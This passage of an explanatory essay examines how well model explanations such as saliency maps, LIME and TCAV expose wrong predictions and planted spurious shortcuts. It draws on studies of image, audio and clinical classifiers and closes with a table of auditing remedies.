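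For the same reason, the surrogate's agreement is only weak evidence that the black box is right. In the second row, the black box is wrong in 25% of all cases and in 23% of the cases where the surrogate agrees with it. If the two made their errors independently, it would be wrong in only 11% of the cases where they agree. A doctor who has never seen the model's outputs can therefore give a better second opinion than a surrogate trained on them.

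A surrogate can be more accurate than its black box when the black box has fitted noise in its training data. The resulting errors are scattered, so a simple rule can't reproduce them and the surrogate smooths them out. An auditor should check for this by scoring the surrogate against the true outcomes as well as against the black box, as *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* does for each rebuilt predictor.

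The auditor needs labelled cases to estimate $b$, $s$ and $j$, and can look up which model is wrong in those cases. The formula is useful for unlabelled cases that resemble the labelled ones. It doesn't hold when there are more than two possible answers, because the two models can then disagree and both be wrong.

### Reason conflicts in 10,000 predictions

Now suppose an auditor compares the explanation of each of 10,000 predictions with the reference reasoning and flags every prediction that has a reason conflict. The result depends on the error rate and on how common conflicts are among wrong and among correct predictions:

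| | 98% accurate | 75% accurate, same conflict rates | 75% accurate, similar conflict rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 200 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Wrong predictions with a conflict | 160 (80%) | 2,000 (80%) | 1,000 (40%) |
| Correct predictions with a conflict | 490 (5%) | 375 (5%) | 2,250 (30%) |
| Share of flagged predictions that are wrong | 25% | 84% | 31% |
| Share of unflagged predictions that are wrong | 0.4% | 7% | 22% |

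With $e$ for the error rate, $h$ for the share of wrong predictions that have a conflict and $c$ for the share of correct ones that do, the odds that a flagged prediction is wrong are

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{flag})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{flag})} = \frac{e}{1-e} \times \frac{h}{c}$$

In the first two columns, $h/c$ stays at 16 while the error rate rises from 2% to 25%, and this rise alone makes a flag far more reliable. In the last column, $h/c$ is only 1.33, and a flag barely changes the odds. The method fails when conflicts become nearly as common in correct predictions as in wrong ones.

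If the aim is to find wrong predictions, most flags in the first column are false alarms, but the flags are still useful because a reviewer who checks the 650 flagged predictions finds 160 of the 200 errors. In the last column, a reviewer who checks the 3,250 flagged predictions finds 1,000 errors, but would find about 810 by checking the same number of predictions at random.

An auditor can estimate $h$ and $c$ before relying on flags. Someone who doesn't know which predictions are wrong compares a sample of explanations with the reference reasoning, and the auditor then counts the conflicts among the wrong predictions and among the correct ones. A dozen predictions of each kind are usually enough to tell a conflict rate of 80% from one of 5%, but telling 40% from 30% takes about 350 of each.

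### Why conflicts can stop separating right from wrong

Moderate accuracy doesn't cause this failure by itself, but the things that make a task hard can also bring $h$ and $c$ together.

When cues are too weak for any input to settle the answer, a model can follow good evidence to a wrong conclusion. *Automated interictal epileptic spike detection from simple and noisy annotations* (2025) describes a network that looks for brief spikes, a sign of epilepsy, in recordings of the brain's magnetic field. In the saliency maps for one test patient, the network's correct detections relied on peaks that appeared on neighbouring channels, which is consistent with clinical knowledge. Its false alarms relied on similar peaks that looked very much like spikes. The researchers took the maps as assurance that the network had learned the right features, and it may have. But comparing the maps with clinical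 knowledge would not have shown which detections were false.

Noisy outcomes have the same effect. If one in four patients in a group will die and nothing in their records indicates which, a model that predicts survival for all of them is right 75% of the time. No model with the same records could do better. Its reasons are the same for the patients who die and those who live, so $h$ equals $c$. Mistakes in the labels add to the problem, since some apparent errors are correct predictions with correct reasons.

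Explanations can also be unstable. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 pairwise comparisons on 24 data sets and concluded that models of different types can make equivalent predictions and still differ in their feature attributions. Where many weak cues overlap, a model can rely on different ones with little effect on its accuracy. Whether its explanation conflicts with the reference reasoning then depends partly on which type of model someone chose. The conflict may be real, but it is little help in judging whether a particular answer is right. LIME adds further randomness because it randomly alters the input, and when all the weights are small, their order can change between runs.

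Statisticians have a related reason for caution. *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) recounts the argument that a model that predicts badly is more likely to misrepresent or miss relevant features of the process that produced the data. This is a serious problem for a scientist studying the process, but an auditor is studying the model, and the audit is meant to find such misrepresentations. The argument therefore implies that weak models will have more genuine conflicts, but not that those conflicts will occur on the predictions the models get wrong.

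If chance causes most of a moderately accurate model's errors but a reversed risk factor causes the rest, the explanations will still show the reversal, just as they would in a better model. The auditing language model found 23 of 24 planted faults in stroke models whose AUC was only about 0.79. However, it had to identify what was wrong with each model, not which patients had wrong predictions.

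### Predicting a model's errors from its explanations

Several studies have measured how well explanations separate wrong predictions from correct ones. In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) trained a second model to predict whether a black box's answer was right. They used two black boxes, one that finds the answer to a question in a passage and one that decides whether one sentence follows from another. Both did well on text like their training data but were right in only 50.5% to 62.1% of cases across five new data sets.

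The procedure was as follows:

1. LIME gives each word a score for its contribution to the black box's answer.
2. A program adds up the scores by type of word, which gives totals such as the score of all proper nouns in the question.
3. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, learns from 500 labelled examples which totals go with wrong answers.

The researchers expected a model to be more likely to be wrong when it overlooks the proper nouns in a question, but they left the details to the random forest, which in effect learned the reference reasoning from labelled cases. As a control, they trained a second random forest on the same types of word but without the LIME scores.

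| Data set | Black box correct | Errors predicted without explanations | Errors predicted with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv (questions) | 62.1% | 63.6% | 70.3% |
| TriviaQA (questions) | 53.2% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 50.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| QNLI (sentence pairs) | 50.5% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| MRPC (sentence pairs) | 57.2% | 71.8% | 73.6% |

The last two columns give the share of cases in which the random forest correctly judged whether the black box was right or wrong. LIME's scores raised this share a lot on SQuAD-Adv, but only by 0.8 to 1.8 points on the others. Ye and Durrett correctly conclude that explanations are useful for this purpose, but the benefit is small on four of the five data sets.

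Unlike the other two sets of questions, SQuAD-Adv has an added sentence in each passage that resembles the question and contains a wrong answer. Many of the black box's errors therefore have a common cause, which shows in the attributions. Answers were scored out of 100 by how far their words overlapped with those of the right answer, and the average over all questions was 68.0. When the black box answered only the quarter of the questions that the random forest rated most likely to be answered correctly, its average was 92.3, compared with 82.9 for the control. A random forest trained on SQuAD-Adv did not work on the other two sets, so it had learned something specific to this trick.

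The high figures for QNLI come mostly from learning the task itself. On a yes-or-no task, knowing whether the black box is right means knowing the right answer, so the control could score 74.0% this way.

A much larger test on medical images found even less. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them on X-rays from that hospital, from Stanford, and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular kind of finding, such as fluid around the lungs. When a network reported a finding, it was wrong 47% to 66% of the time, depending on the network and the site.

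The reference reasoning was that evidence of a chest disease lies in the chest. For each saliency map, the researchers calculated

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest occupies}}$$

Scores spread evenly over the image give an $E$ of 1, and a lower value means the network relied more on areas outside the chest. The AUC measured how well a high $E$ separated correct findings from wrong ones, with 0.5 as chance.

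For the convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, the AUC was 0.484 at the training hospital and 0.618 in Hanoi. The network's own confidence had higher AUCs, 0.646 and 0.685. Adding $E$ to an error detector based on confidence never raised its AUC by more than 0.011 for either network, and in Hanoi it lowered the AUC for the convolutional network by 0.023. At the training hospital, after accounting for confidence, predictions whose maps concentrated more on the chest were wrong slightly more often, so the detector learned to treat that concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi the relation was reversed. Chapagai and colleagues think much of this reversal reflects the mix of diseases the network reported at each hospital.

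Both networks passed the random-weights test, so the maps depended on what the networks had learned. But the convolutional network almost never contradicted the reference. Fewer than 3% of its reported findings had an $E$ below 1, and the typical $E$ was about the same for correct and wrong findings. The researchers explain that a confident false positive comes from strong evidence for a disease, and that this evidence is in the chest, as it is when the disease is present.

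The reference was also very loose, since it allowed any part of the chest for any disease. A stricter one would require the map to peak inside the area that radiologists had outlined, but this would produce conflicts in many correct predictions. At Stanford, the convolutional network's map peaked outside the outline for about 31% of the outlined findings that the network had correctly reported, which is close to the 30% in the last column of the illustration. The study also had no human readers, who might notice things that a single number doesn't capture.

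Other work on images supports this. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) measured the smallest set of pixels a classifier needs to give its output. On ImageNet, these sets were 2.6% larger when the classifier was wrong, a statistically significant difference but too small to show whether the classifier is wrong about any one image. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) notes that attribution maps for correct and misclassified images often look alike. *CASE* (2025) suggests one reason: many saliency maps hardly change when the researcher asks for the evidence for a different label. If so, the explanation method is at fault, and better methods might show a clearer difference.

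### What happens when errors are very rare

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, give a real example of how the error rate affects flags. Their method needs access to a language model's internals, so a black-box auditor can't use it. For each step the model writes while solving a problem, they map which internal features influenced the output, and a classifier judges from the map's shape whether the step is wrong.

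The classifier was clearly better than the alternatives. Its AUC was 0.925 on arithmetic and 0.702 on school word problems, compared with 0.765 and 0.626 for the best alternative on each. On true-or-false expressions, its AUC was 0.759, but only 0.2% of the steps were wrong. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, the classifier had to flag 79% of the correct ones as well. In 10,000 steps, it would flag 19 of the 20 wrong steps and about 7,900 correct ones, so only about one flag in 400 would mark an error.

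Solutions to harder arithmetic problems contained more wrong steps. The classifier told wrong steps from correct ones about as well on these problems, but the share of its flags that were right generally rose, as it does between the first two columns of the illustration. The patterns that indicated errors also differed between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic had an AUC of only 0.570 on word problems, worse than the best method that needed no training. An auditor therefore can't assume that $h$ and $c$ measured on one task hold for another.

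### Whether better models have better explanations

If explanations described accurate models more faithfully, $h/c$ might improve along with accuracy. In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2022) studied how the link between explanations and outputs varies with accuracy in 30,000 small image classifiers. The classifiers shared an architecture but differed in training settings such as the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights).

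The researchers measured how much a change of settings altered a classifier's output for a picture and how much it altered the saliency map for the same picture. If a map mainly reflects the output, the two effects should be correlated. As an ideal case, they used an "explanation" that repeats the output, which gives a perfect correlation.

For two of the four saliency methods, plain gradients and integrated gradients, the correlation rose with accuracy but dropped in the most accurate 1% of classifiers. It stayed well below the ideal throughout. The researchers then separated the settings' direct influence on the maps from their influence through the output. The gap between the ideal and the actual maps grew as the classifiers improved. For the other two methods, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the settings' influence was direct.

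These results don't support trusting explanations more because a model is accurate. But they also don't show that explanations of accurate models are worse at exposing errors, which Karimi and colleagues did not measure. The best classifiers also gave very similar outputs, and a correlation can fall just because one of the two quantities hardly varies. Each classifier had fewer than 5,000 weights, so the pattern may differ in networks of the size people use today.

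### One wrong prediction or a systematic fault

So far, a flag has counted as a success if the flagged prediction is wrong. But an auditor who wants to repair the model is looking for a fault that affects many predictions, and a conflict can help find one even when the flagged prediction is right.

Suppose a model is wrong for 25% of patients. An auditor collects 400 predictions whose explanations give most of the weight to the record number, and finds that 160 of them (40%) are wrong. The usual error rate would give about 100 errors, and chance alone would very rarely produce even 125. The excess suggests a fault in how the model treats these patients, although each of these predictions is still more likely to be right than wrong. These patients might also be harder to diagnose, so the auditor still has to change the record numbers and check whether the predictions change.

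Sometimes a single error is enough to suggest where to look. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) describes a photograph of a jay that a network labelled "little blue heron". Other explanation methods produced phrases such as "bird in motion", which would fit almost any picture of a bird. The paper's method produced "wetland habitat", and most training pictures of little blue herons show them in wetlands. If the network relies on the background, it should also mislabel other birds in wetlands and little blue herons elsewhere. The auditor can test this with pictures of both.

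Researchers can also find patterns in a model's errors without explanations of the model. In *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022) studied a model that answers questions about pictures. They described each test question by features such as its opening words and the objects in the picture, then had a program learn rules that predict when the model will be wrong. One rule was that the model wrongly answers 82.7% of questions that begin with "what" and ask about a letter. This rule and similar ones for web addresses and dates suggested that the model couldn't read text in images. Sending such questions to a system that can read text raised overall accuracy only from 69.64% to 69.82%, because they were a small part of the test.

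Some of the rules exposed a fault in the scoring rather than in the model. When asked where the lemon was, the model answered "on plate", and the scoring counted this as wrong because the expected answer was "on right". The 404 rules covered only 14.1% of the model's errors. For a second model, which answered common-sense questions, 81 rules covered 60.8%. Errors outside the rules may be isolated or may follow patterns that the chosen features can't express. Gao and colleagues use features of the input, so their rules show where a model fails but not what it relied on, which an explanation can show.

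### When the test data share the shortcut

The difference between a wrong prediction and a systematic fault matters most when a model is very accurate on test data that contain the same spurious signal as its training data. The model then gets the right answers for a bad reason, and its explanations conflict with the reference reasoning for correct and wrong predictions alike. If 60% of each have a conflict, $h/c$ is 1, so a flag doesn't help find the wrong test predictions. But the model relies on the spurious signal most of the time, and its accuracy could fall sharply wherever the signal is missing, as the newsgroup classifier's did on web pages.

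Even rare conflicts can matter. The model with 98% accuracy had 490 conflicts in its correct predictions. If it had relied entirely on a hospital's marker in all of them, and the marker meant nothing at another hospital, about half of those predictions would be wrong there, adding about 245 errors to the original 200.

When a model achieves high test accuracy by relying on a shortcut, a conflict between its explanation and known correct reasoning may be the only warning. A surrogate fitted to the model's outputs will agree with it because the surrogate learns the same shortcut. The model's confidence doesn't help either, since it can be just as high when the answer comes from a spurious signal. Chapagai and colleagues note that chest X-ray models often do worse at a new hospital, partly because they have learned shortcuts specific to the old one, and that many of the resulting errors look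 no less confident than correct answers. An auditor should therefore not dismiss a conflict because the prediction was right, but should test the model on cases where the suspect signal no longer predicts the true answer, such as data from another site.

However, accuracy can also drop at another site because the model's cut-off doesn't suit the patients there, so a drop doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut. In the same X-ray study, the convolutional network detected 42% of cases of fluid in the lungs at the training hospital and 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford patients reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.83. Much of the loss came from using the cut-off chosen at the training hospital, and the researchers recommend resetting it with a sample of local patients.

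## Faults that explanations miss and people overlook

An auditor can test a model for a shortcut only after someone has thought of it. Explanations are supposed to suggest shortcuts to test for, as they did for the students who spotted the snow behind the wolves. To measure how often this works, researchers plant a fault in a model, then check whether the explanation shows it and whether people who see the explanation notice the fault. Most of these experiments use image classifiers, and the results are poor for many kinds of fault.

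### Four planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four faults and made saliency maps with about 15 methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and many gradient-based ones. They compared the maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high.

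| Planted fault | Maps compared | SSIM | Did the maps show the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bird in front of sky, every dog in front of bamboo | The network's map and an ideal map of the background | 0.78–0.98 | Yes |
| 10% of training labels flipped | Maps of the same picture from networks trained with its right and its wrong label | 0.73–0.99 | No |
| Trained weights reset to random values | Maps before and after | High for methods that alter the gradients | Not with those methods |
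| Pictures of clothing given to networks trained on other things | Maps from those networks and from a network trained on clothing | 0.12–0.93 | Often not to the eye |

A high score is good in the first row, where it means the map matches the right answer, but bad in the other rows, where it means the map looks much the same with the fault as without it.

The network with the background fault labelled 97% of pictures "correctly" when they showed only sky or bamboo, so it had learned the backgrounds. The scores in the table use a lenient ideal map, which accounts for how the network's map looks for the background alone. Against a stricter ideal, with equal weight everywhere on the background and none on the animal, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. Those two methods square the gradients or take their variance, which probably concentrates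 the map in a few bright pixels. Such a map looks very different from the stricter ideal, even if all the bright pixels are in the background.

The maps did not reveal the flipped labels, perhaps because a network that has learned to label a certain dog as a bird may still base its answer on the dog, so its explanation would not conflict with the correct reasoning. Adebayo and colleagues had more success with self-influence, which estimates how much a training example affects the model's error on that example. A mislabelled picture tends to score high because little else in the data supports its label. In a test with 50 examples, the researchers had to check an average of 11% of the training set. They call the approach promising but say it needs more testing.

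The third fault is the random weights used in the random-weights check. Guided Backpropagation and five similar methods failed to show this fault in the upper layers. An auditor would probably notice it without a saliency map, since a network with random upper layers gives mostly wrong answers.

The last fault is a mismatch between the inputs and the training data. The researchers gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet. With plain gradients, the maps from the digit network had an SSIM of 0.70 with those from a network trained on clothing, but their pixel rankings had a correlation of only 0.001. A person would see the outline of a shirt in both maps. A program could detect the difference by comparing the rankings, but it would need a properly trained network for the comparison, and an auditor who had one would use it instead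 of the faulty network.

### What 54 people made of the maps

The same researchers asked 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% had some experience of machine learning. They saw photographs of dogs, each with the model's predicted breed and a saliency map, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready to sell. They judged a sound model, one trained on random labels, one whose last layer had random weights, one tested only on breeds missing from its training data, and one that had learned to recognise each breed by its background (beagles in canyons, pugs on a highway).

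The testers clearly rejected the first three faulty models, but mainly because of the predicted breeds. Anyone who knows dogs can see that a model is faulty when it calls a pug a Saint Bernard. The researchers had randomised all the training labels instead of flipping 10%, so the experiment does not show that people can detect a few wrong labels.

The model with the background fault was the real test of the maps. Its test pictures had the same backgrounds as its training pictures, so the predicted breeds would have given little away. The average ratings were:

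| | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Model that relied on the background | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, people rated the sound model higher than the faulty one by about one and a half points or more. With integrated gradients, they rated the faulty model slightly higher. For every method, a majority said that the faulty model's map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, yet some still recommended selling the model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people may not make reliable decisions even when a map can show a fault. That seems right, though the ratings for plain gradients and SmoothGrad are more encouraging than their summary suggests. They add that people may rely less on the predicted labels in an unfamiliar task, where they cannot tell whether a label is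 right.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Unlike the researchers in the 2020 experiment, an auditor usually doesn't know what the maps should show. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a tag that one hospital prints on its images.

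They built such networks to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grade knee arthritis, and recognise dog breeds. For each task, they tied one spurious signal to one class. The signal was a small tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-ray task, for example, every training image of a child before puberty carried the signal.

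To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to pictures that did not contain it. If $j$ is the class tied to the signal, $x$ a picture without it and $x^{+}$ the same picture with it, then

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

If 1,000 X-rays of older children get the right label, and 900 of them switch to "pre-puberty" when someone pastes in the tag, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals and clean if it scored below 0.1 for all signals and classes. Computing the score requires only the network's inputs and outputs, so an auditor who suspects a particular signal can test for it without an explanation.

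They then made three comparisons with SSIM, each for a different situation:

- **Known signal.** The picture contains the signal, and the faulty network's map should match an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high score is good.
- **Unknown signal.** The picture does not contain the signal. The faulty network's map is compared with a clean network's. A high score is bad, because nothing in the map would alert the engineer.
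- **False alarm.** The picture contains the signal, and the comparison is again between the faulty and the clean network. A high score is bad, because the clean network then looks faulty too.

For the X-rays of hands, the scores were:

| Comparison | Tag, three gradient methods | Tag, Guided Backpropagation | Blur, three gradient methods | Blur, Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
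| Unknown signal | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

When the engineer knows about the tag and checks a picture that has one, the saliency map highlights it. The results for the stripes were similar. The blur hardly shows up even when she knows about it. One likely reason is that a saliency map shows which parts of a picture the network used, but not which features of those parts. Even if the map highlighted the whole background, she would still have to guess whether the network had used the colour, the texture or the sharpness.

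Explanations can also raise false alarms, which are just as worrying. On the dog pictures with a tag, the plain-gradient maps of a clean network matched the ideal map of the tag slightly better (0.76) than those of the faulty network (0.71). The map may highlight the tag only because it has sharp edges and stands out. An auditor who saw only the clean network's map would report a fault that does not exist. Pasting the tag onto other pictures would expose the mistake, because doing so rarely changes the clean network's output to the class in question.

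The scores for an unknown signal are harder to interpret. For three of the four methods, they are at the "weak similarity" end of the scale, which means that the faulty and clean networks' maps did differ. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless take the scores as evidence that an engineer could not detect the fault from the maps. Their conclusion holds because the engineer has only the faulty network's map and no clean one to compare it with. Maps from two clean networks trained separately might also differ just as much, but the paper doesn't report how much they differ.

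### Why an unsuspected fault may never come up

People look at explanations one at a time, so they see only a small sample. Suppose 1% of a hospital's X-rays carry the tag and an auditor inspects the maps of 50 randomly chosen images. The chance that none of them has a tag is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

The auditor would have to inspect about 300 images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one tag. If the images come from a hospital that doesn't use the tag, the auditor will never see one. The students in the husky experiment had a much easier task because they saw ten photographs in which the snow was clearly visible.

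Even with a picture that contains the tag, the auditor may miss the fault unless they ask for the map of the class that the tag favours. If the tag pushes the network towards "pre-puberty" and the auditor asks what counted as evidence for "late puberty", the tag may not stand out.

Other kinds of explanation have the same weakness. The 2022 study also tested TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user supplies. The user collects pictures of the concept, such as a wrist or a hospital tag, and TCAV searches the network for a matching pattern. TCAV detected the reliance on the tag and the stripes when given those concepts, but it did not detect the blur. It was less prone to false alarms than the saliency maps. When given only medical concepts, namely the bones and joints a radiologist would examine, it produced scores that did not differ significantly between the faulty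 and clean networks, so testing only those concepts would not have revealed the faults.

The third kind of explanation ranks the training examples by their influence on the model's error for a given picture. If the picture has a tag, tagged training images fill the top of the list, which is a strong clue, but otherwise there is no particular reason for them to appear there. A common quality score for such lists is the share of top-ranked examples that belong to the same class as the picture. This score rose for the faulty networks because all the tagged images belong to one class, so an auditor who relied on it would have been more confident in the worse model.

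Faults are easier to find in models that use tables of data. The language model that audited the stroke models could list every column and vary each one, so it could find a fault without first guessing which input was involved. A photograph does not come with a list of features to vary, such as tags, stripes and blurs. An auditor can partly make up for this by choosing some pictures from every hospital and scanner, along with the pictures in each class that the model is most confident about, since a strong shortcut tends to produce confident answers.

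### Telling people what to look for

In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. About half of them had trained a machine learning model. The researchers told one group that the model might rely on spurious signals and left the other group in the dark. Some participants saw only predictions, and the rest also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The median ratings were:

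| Explanation | Clean model, not warned | Clean model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had both TCAV and a warning rated the faulty model below the middle of the scale. The paper concludes that none of the methods works for people who don't know about the signal.

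This is fair if "works" means that people reject the model, but SmoothGrad and TCAV did have some effect. Without a warning, people who saw no explanation gave both models a 4, while those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations rated the faulty model one point lower than the clean one. The lists of training examples didn't help, since people who saw them gave every model a 3. A one-point drop to "undecided" would not stop a company from selling a model, but it might lead an auditor to run a test.

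The warning had little effect on people with SmoothGrad maps, even though the maps point to a visible signal. A general warning and a map do not seem to be enough unless somebody also names the signal to look for. The planted signals were also stronger than many natural ones, since each appeared throughout one class and changed more than 85% of the outputs. People would probably find a weaker shortcut harder to spot.

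### A trained classifier reads the same maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the explanations do contain evidence of unknown signals, but the earlier measures could not detect it. They object, in part, that SSIM is hard to interpret. In their toy example, heatmaps of pure noise still scored 0.965 on the measure for a known signal, where a perfect explanation scores 1. The earlier 2022 study had reported a similarity of almost zero between two noise images, so the scores seem to depend heavily on how one prepares the images.

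They replace the human judge with a second classifier, in four steps:

1. For each spurious signal, train 100 networks that rely on it and 100 that don't.
2. Make explanations with 70 networks of each kind.
3. Train a classifier to tell from a single explanation whether it came from a faulty or a clean network.
4. Test it on explanations from the remaining 30 networks of each kind. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 50% is chance.

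The idea comes from information theory. For an ideal classifier, the average loss, measured in bits, would be

$$\text{loss} = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if faulty and clean networks produce the same range of explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. Real classifiers were usually not good enough for this equation to hold, so the researchers report accuracy instead. It has the advantage that they can compare different kinds of explanation on one scale.

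They used two sets of computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The signals were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole picture. Each range in the table covers all three signals, and "unrelated pictures" have no signal and belong to a class that was never tied to one:

| Explanation | dSprites, all pictures | dSprites, unrelated pictures | 3dshapes, all pictures | 3dshapes, unrelated pictures |
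|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (integrated gradients) | 72–83% | 59–69% | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| Influential training examples | 80–89% | 71–86% | 68–87% | 62–84% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 58–65% | 57–72% | 56–64% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier could almost always detect from the heatmap of an unrelated picture that the network relied on a signal somewhere else. Cardozo and colleagues say that a person would see nothing unusual in these heatmaps.

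This doesn't contradict the experiments with people, because the two tests measure different things. The classifier for the stripe was trained on 70 networks that relied on the stripe and scored on 30 more that relied on the same stripe. Although the signal was missing from some of the pictures, the classifier's training had included examples of this fault. An auditor with one suspicious network doesn't have 70 known examples of its fault. An auditor who knew enough to build them could instead add the stripe to some pictures and compute the spurious score, with far less work.

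The paper shows that a shortcut can leave traces in explanations of unrelated pictures. A detector trained on many kinds of planted fault would be very useful if it could recognise a new kind, but this experiment did not test one. Explanations of simple rendered shapes may also be much easier to tell apart than explanations of X-rays.

### A cough in the happy recordings

The most favourable result comes from *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), in which Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues added a cough to every recording labelled "happy" in a collection of emotional speech. A model trained on the altered recordings separated the happy ones from the rest with an AUC of 0.943, compared with 0.761 for a model trained on the originals. Someone looking only at test performance would have mistaken the fault for a big improvement.

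The explanation method works like LIME, except that it silences random stretches of the recording instead of greying out patches of an image, and fits a random forest instead of a linear model. It rates the importance of each tenth of a second. The pieces it rated most important coincided with the coughs, with an average AUC of 0.92. In the paper's example, the model trained on the original recordings gave most weight to the word "great" and some to the cough.

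The researchers write that in a real case, with a fault unknown to the developer, such explanations "would effectively expose the problem". That is plausible here, but they did not test it. They scored the explanations against the known positions of the coughs, so nobody had to find the fault from the explanations. A cough is also the easiest kind of signal to find. It is brief, it was in every happy recording, and anyone who played back the highlighted part would recognise it and know that it has nothing to do with happiness. A faint hum from one microphone, the audio equivalent of the blur, would be harder to find because there would be no single moment to highlight.

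### Clinicians who followed a biased model

The people in these studies were judging whether a model was any good, whereas a doctor who uses one is trying to diagnose a patient and has much less reason to question the model. Regulators have recommended explanations partly in the hope that they will help such users catch the model's errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

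The participants reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. Half the participants also saw image-based explanations. The biased models' explanations clearly showed that the models used irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

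Without AI, the participants' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The predictions changed this by the following number of percentage points:

| | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. The interval is too wide to rule out a useful benefit, but even at its upper end, clinicians with explanations would have done worse than with no AI. Each participant saw only three biased cases, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. An auditor who compared 50 such maps might well see that they repeatedly highlighted the bones.

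Explanations may add little even when the model is helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the model's predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps, but the gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so the evidence on how clinicians use explanations is still limited.

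A hospital should therefore not rely on bedside explanations to catch a fault that its auditors missed. During the audit, reviewers can judge the reasons before they see the prediction, so that they don't excuse a bad reason because the answer looks correct. Auditors can also check whether reviewers are reading the explanations at all. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a trial in which clinicians received explanations whose contributions the researchers had secretly shuffled between the inputs. If reviewers accept shuffled explanations as readily as real ones, their approval of the real ones is weak evidence that those explanations are sound.

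### What to do about each kind of fault

Most of the remedies below test the model, the data or the inputs directly instead of using an explanation, and several take less time than reading a few hundred maps.

| Kind of fault | Is a conflict likely to show? | What to do instead, or as well |
|---|---|---|
| Visible signal in one place that someone suspects (tag, stripe, cough) | Yes, if the input contains it and the explanation is for the class it favours, but clean models can cause false alarms | Add the signal to inputs without it and count how many outputs change |
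| Visible signal that nobody suspects | Only if it happens to be in the inputs inspected and a reader recognises it | Inspect inputs from every source, and test the model on data from a new one |
| Signal with no clear location (blur, noise, a hum) | Rarely | Blur, sharpen or add noise to a set of inputs and watch the outputs |
| Wrong labels in the training data | No, since the model may look in the right place | Have a second person relabel a sample, starting with the examples that have the highest self-influence |
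| Damaged weights | Not with methods that ignore the upper layers | Run a fixed set of test cases after every installation and compare the outputs with the earlier ones |
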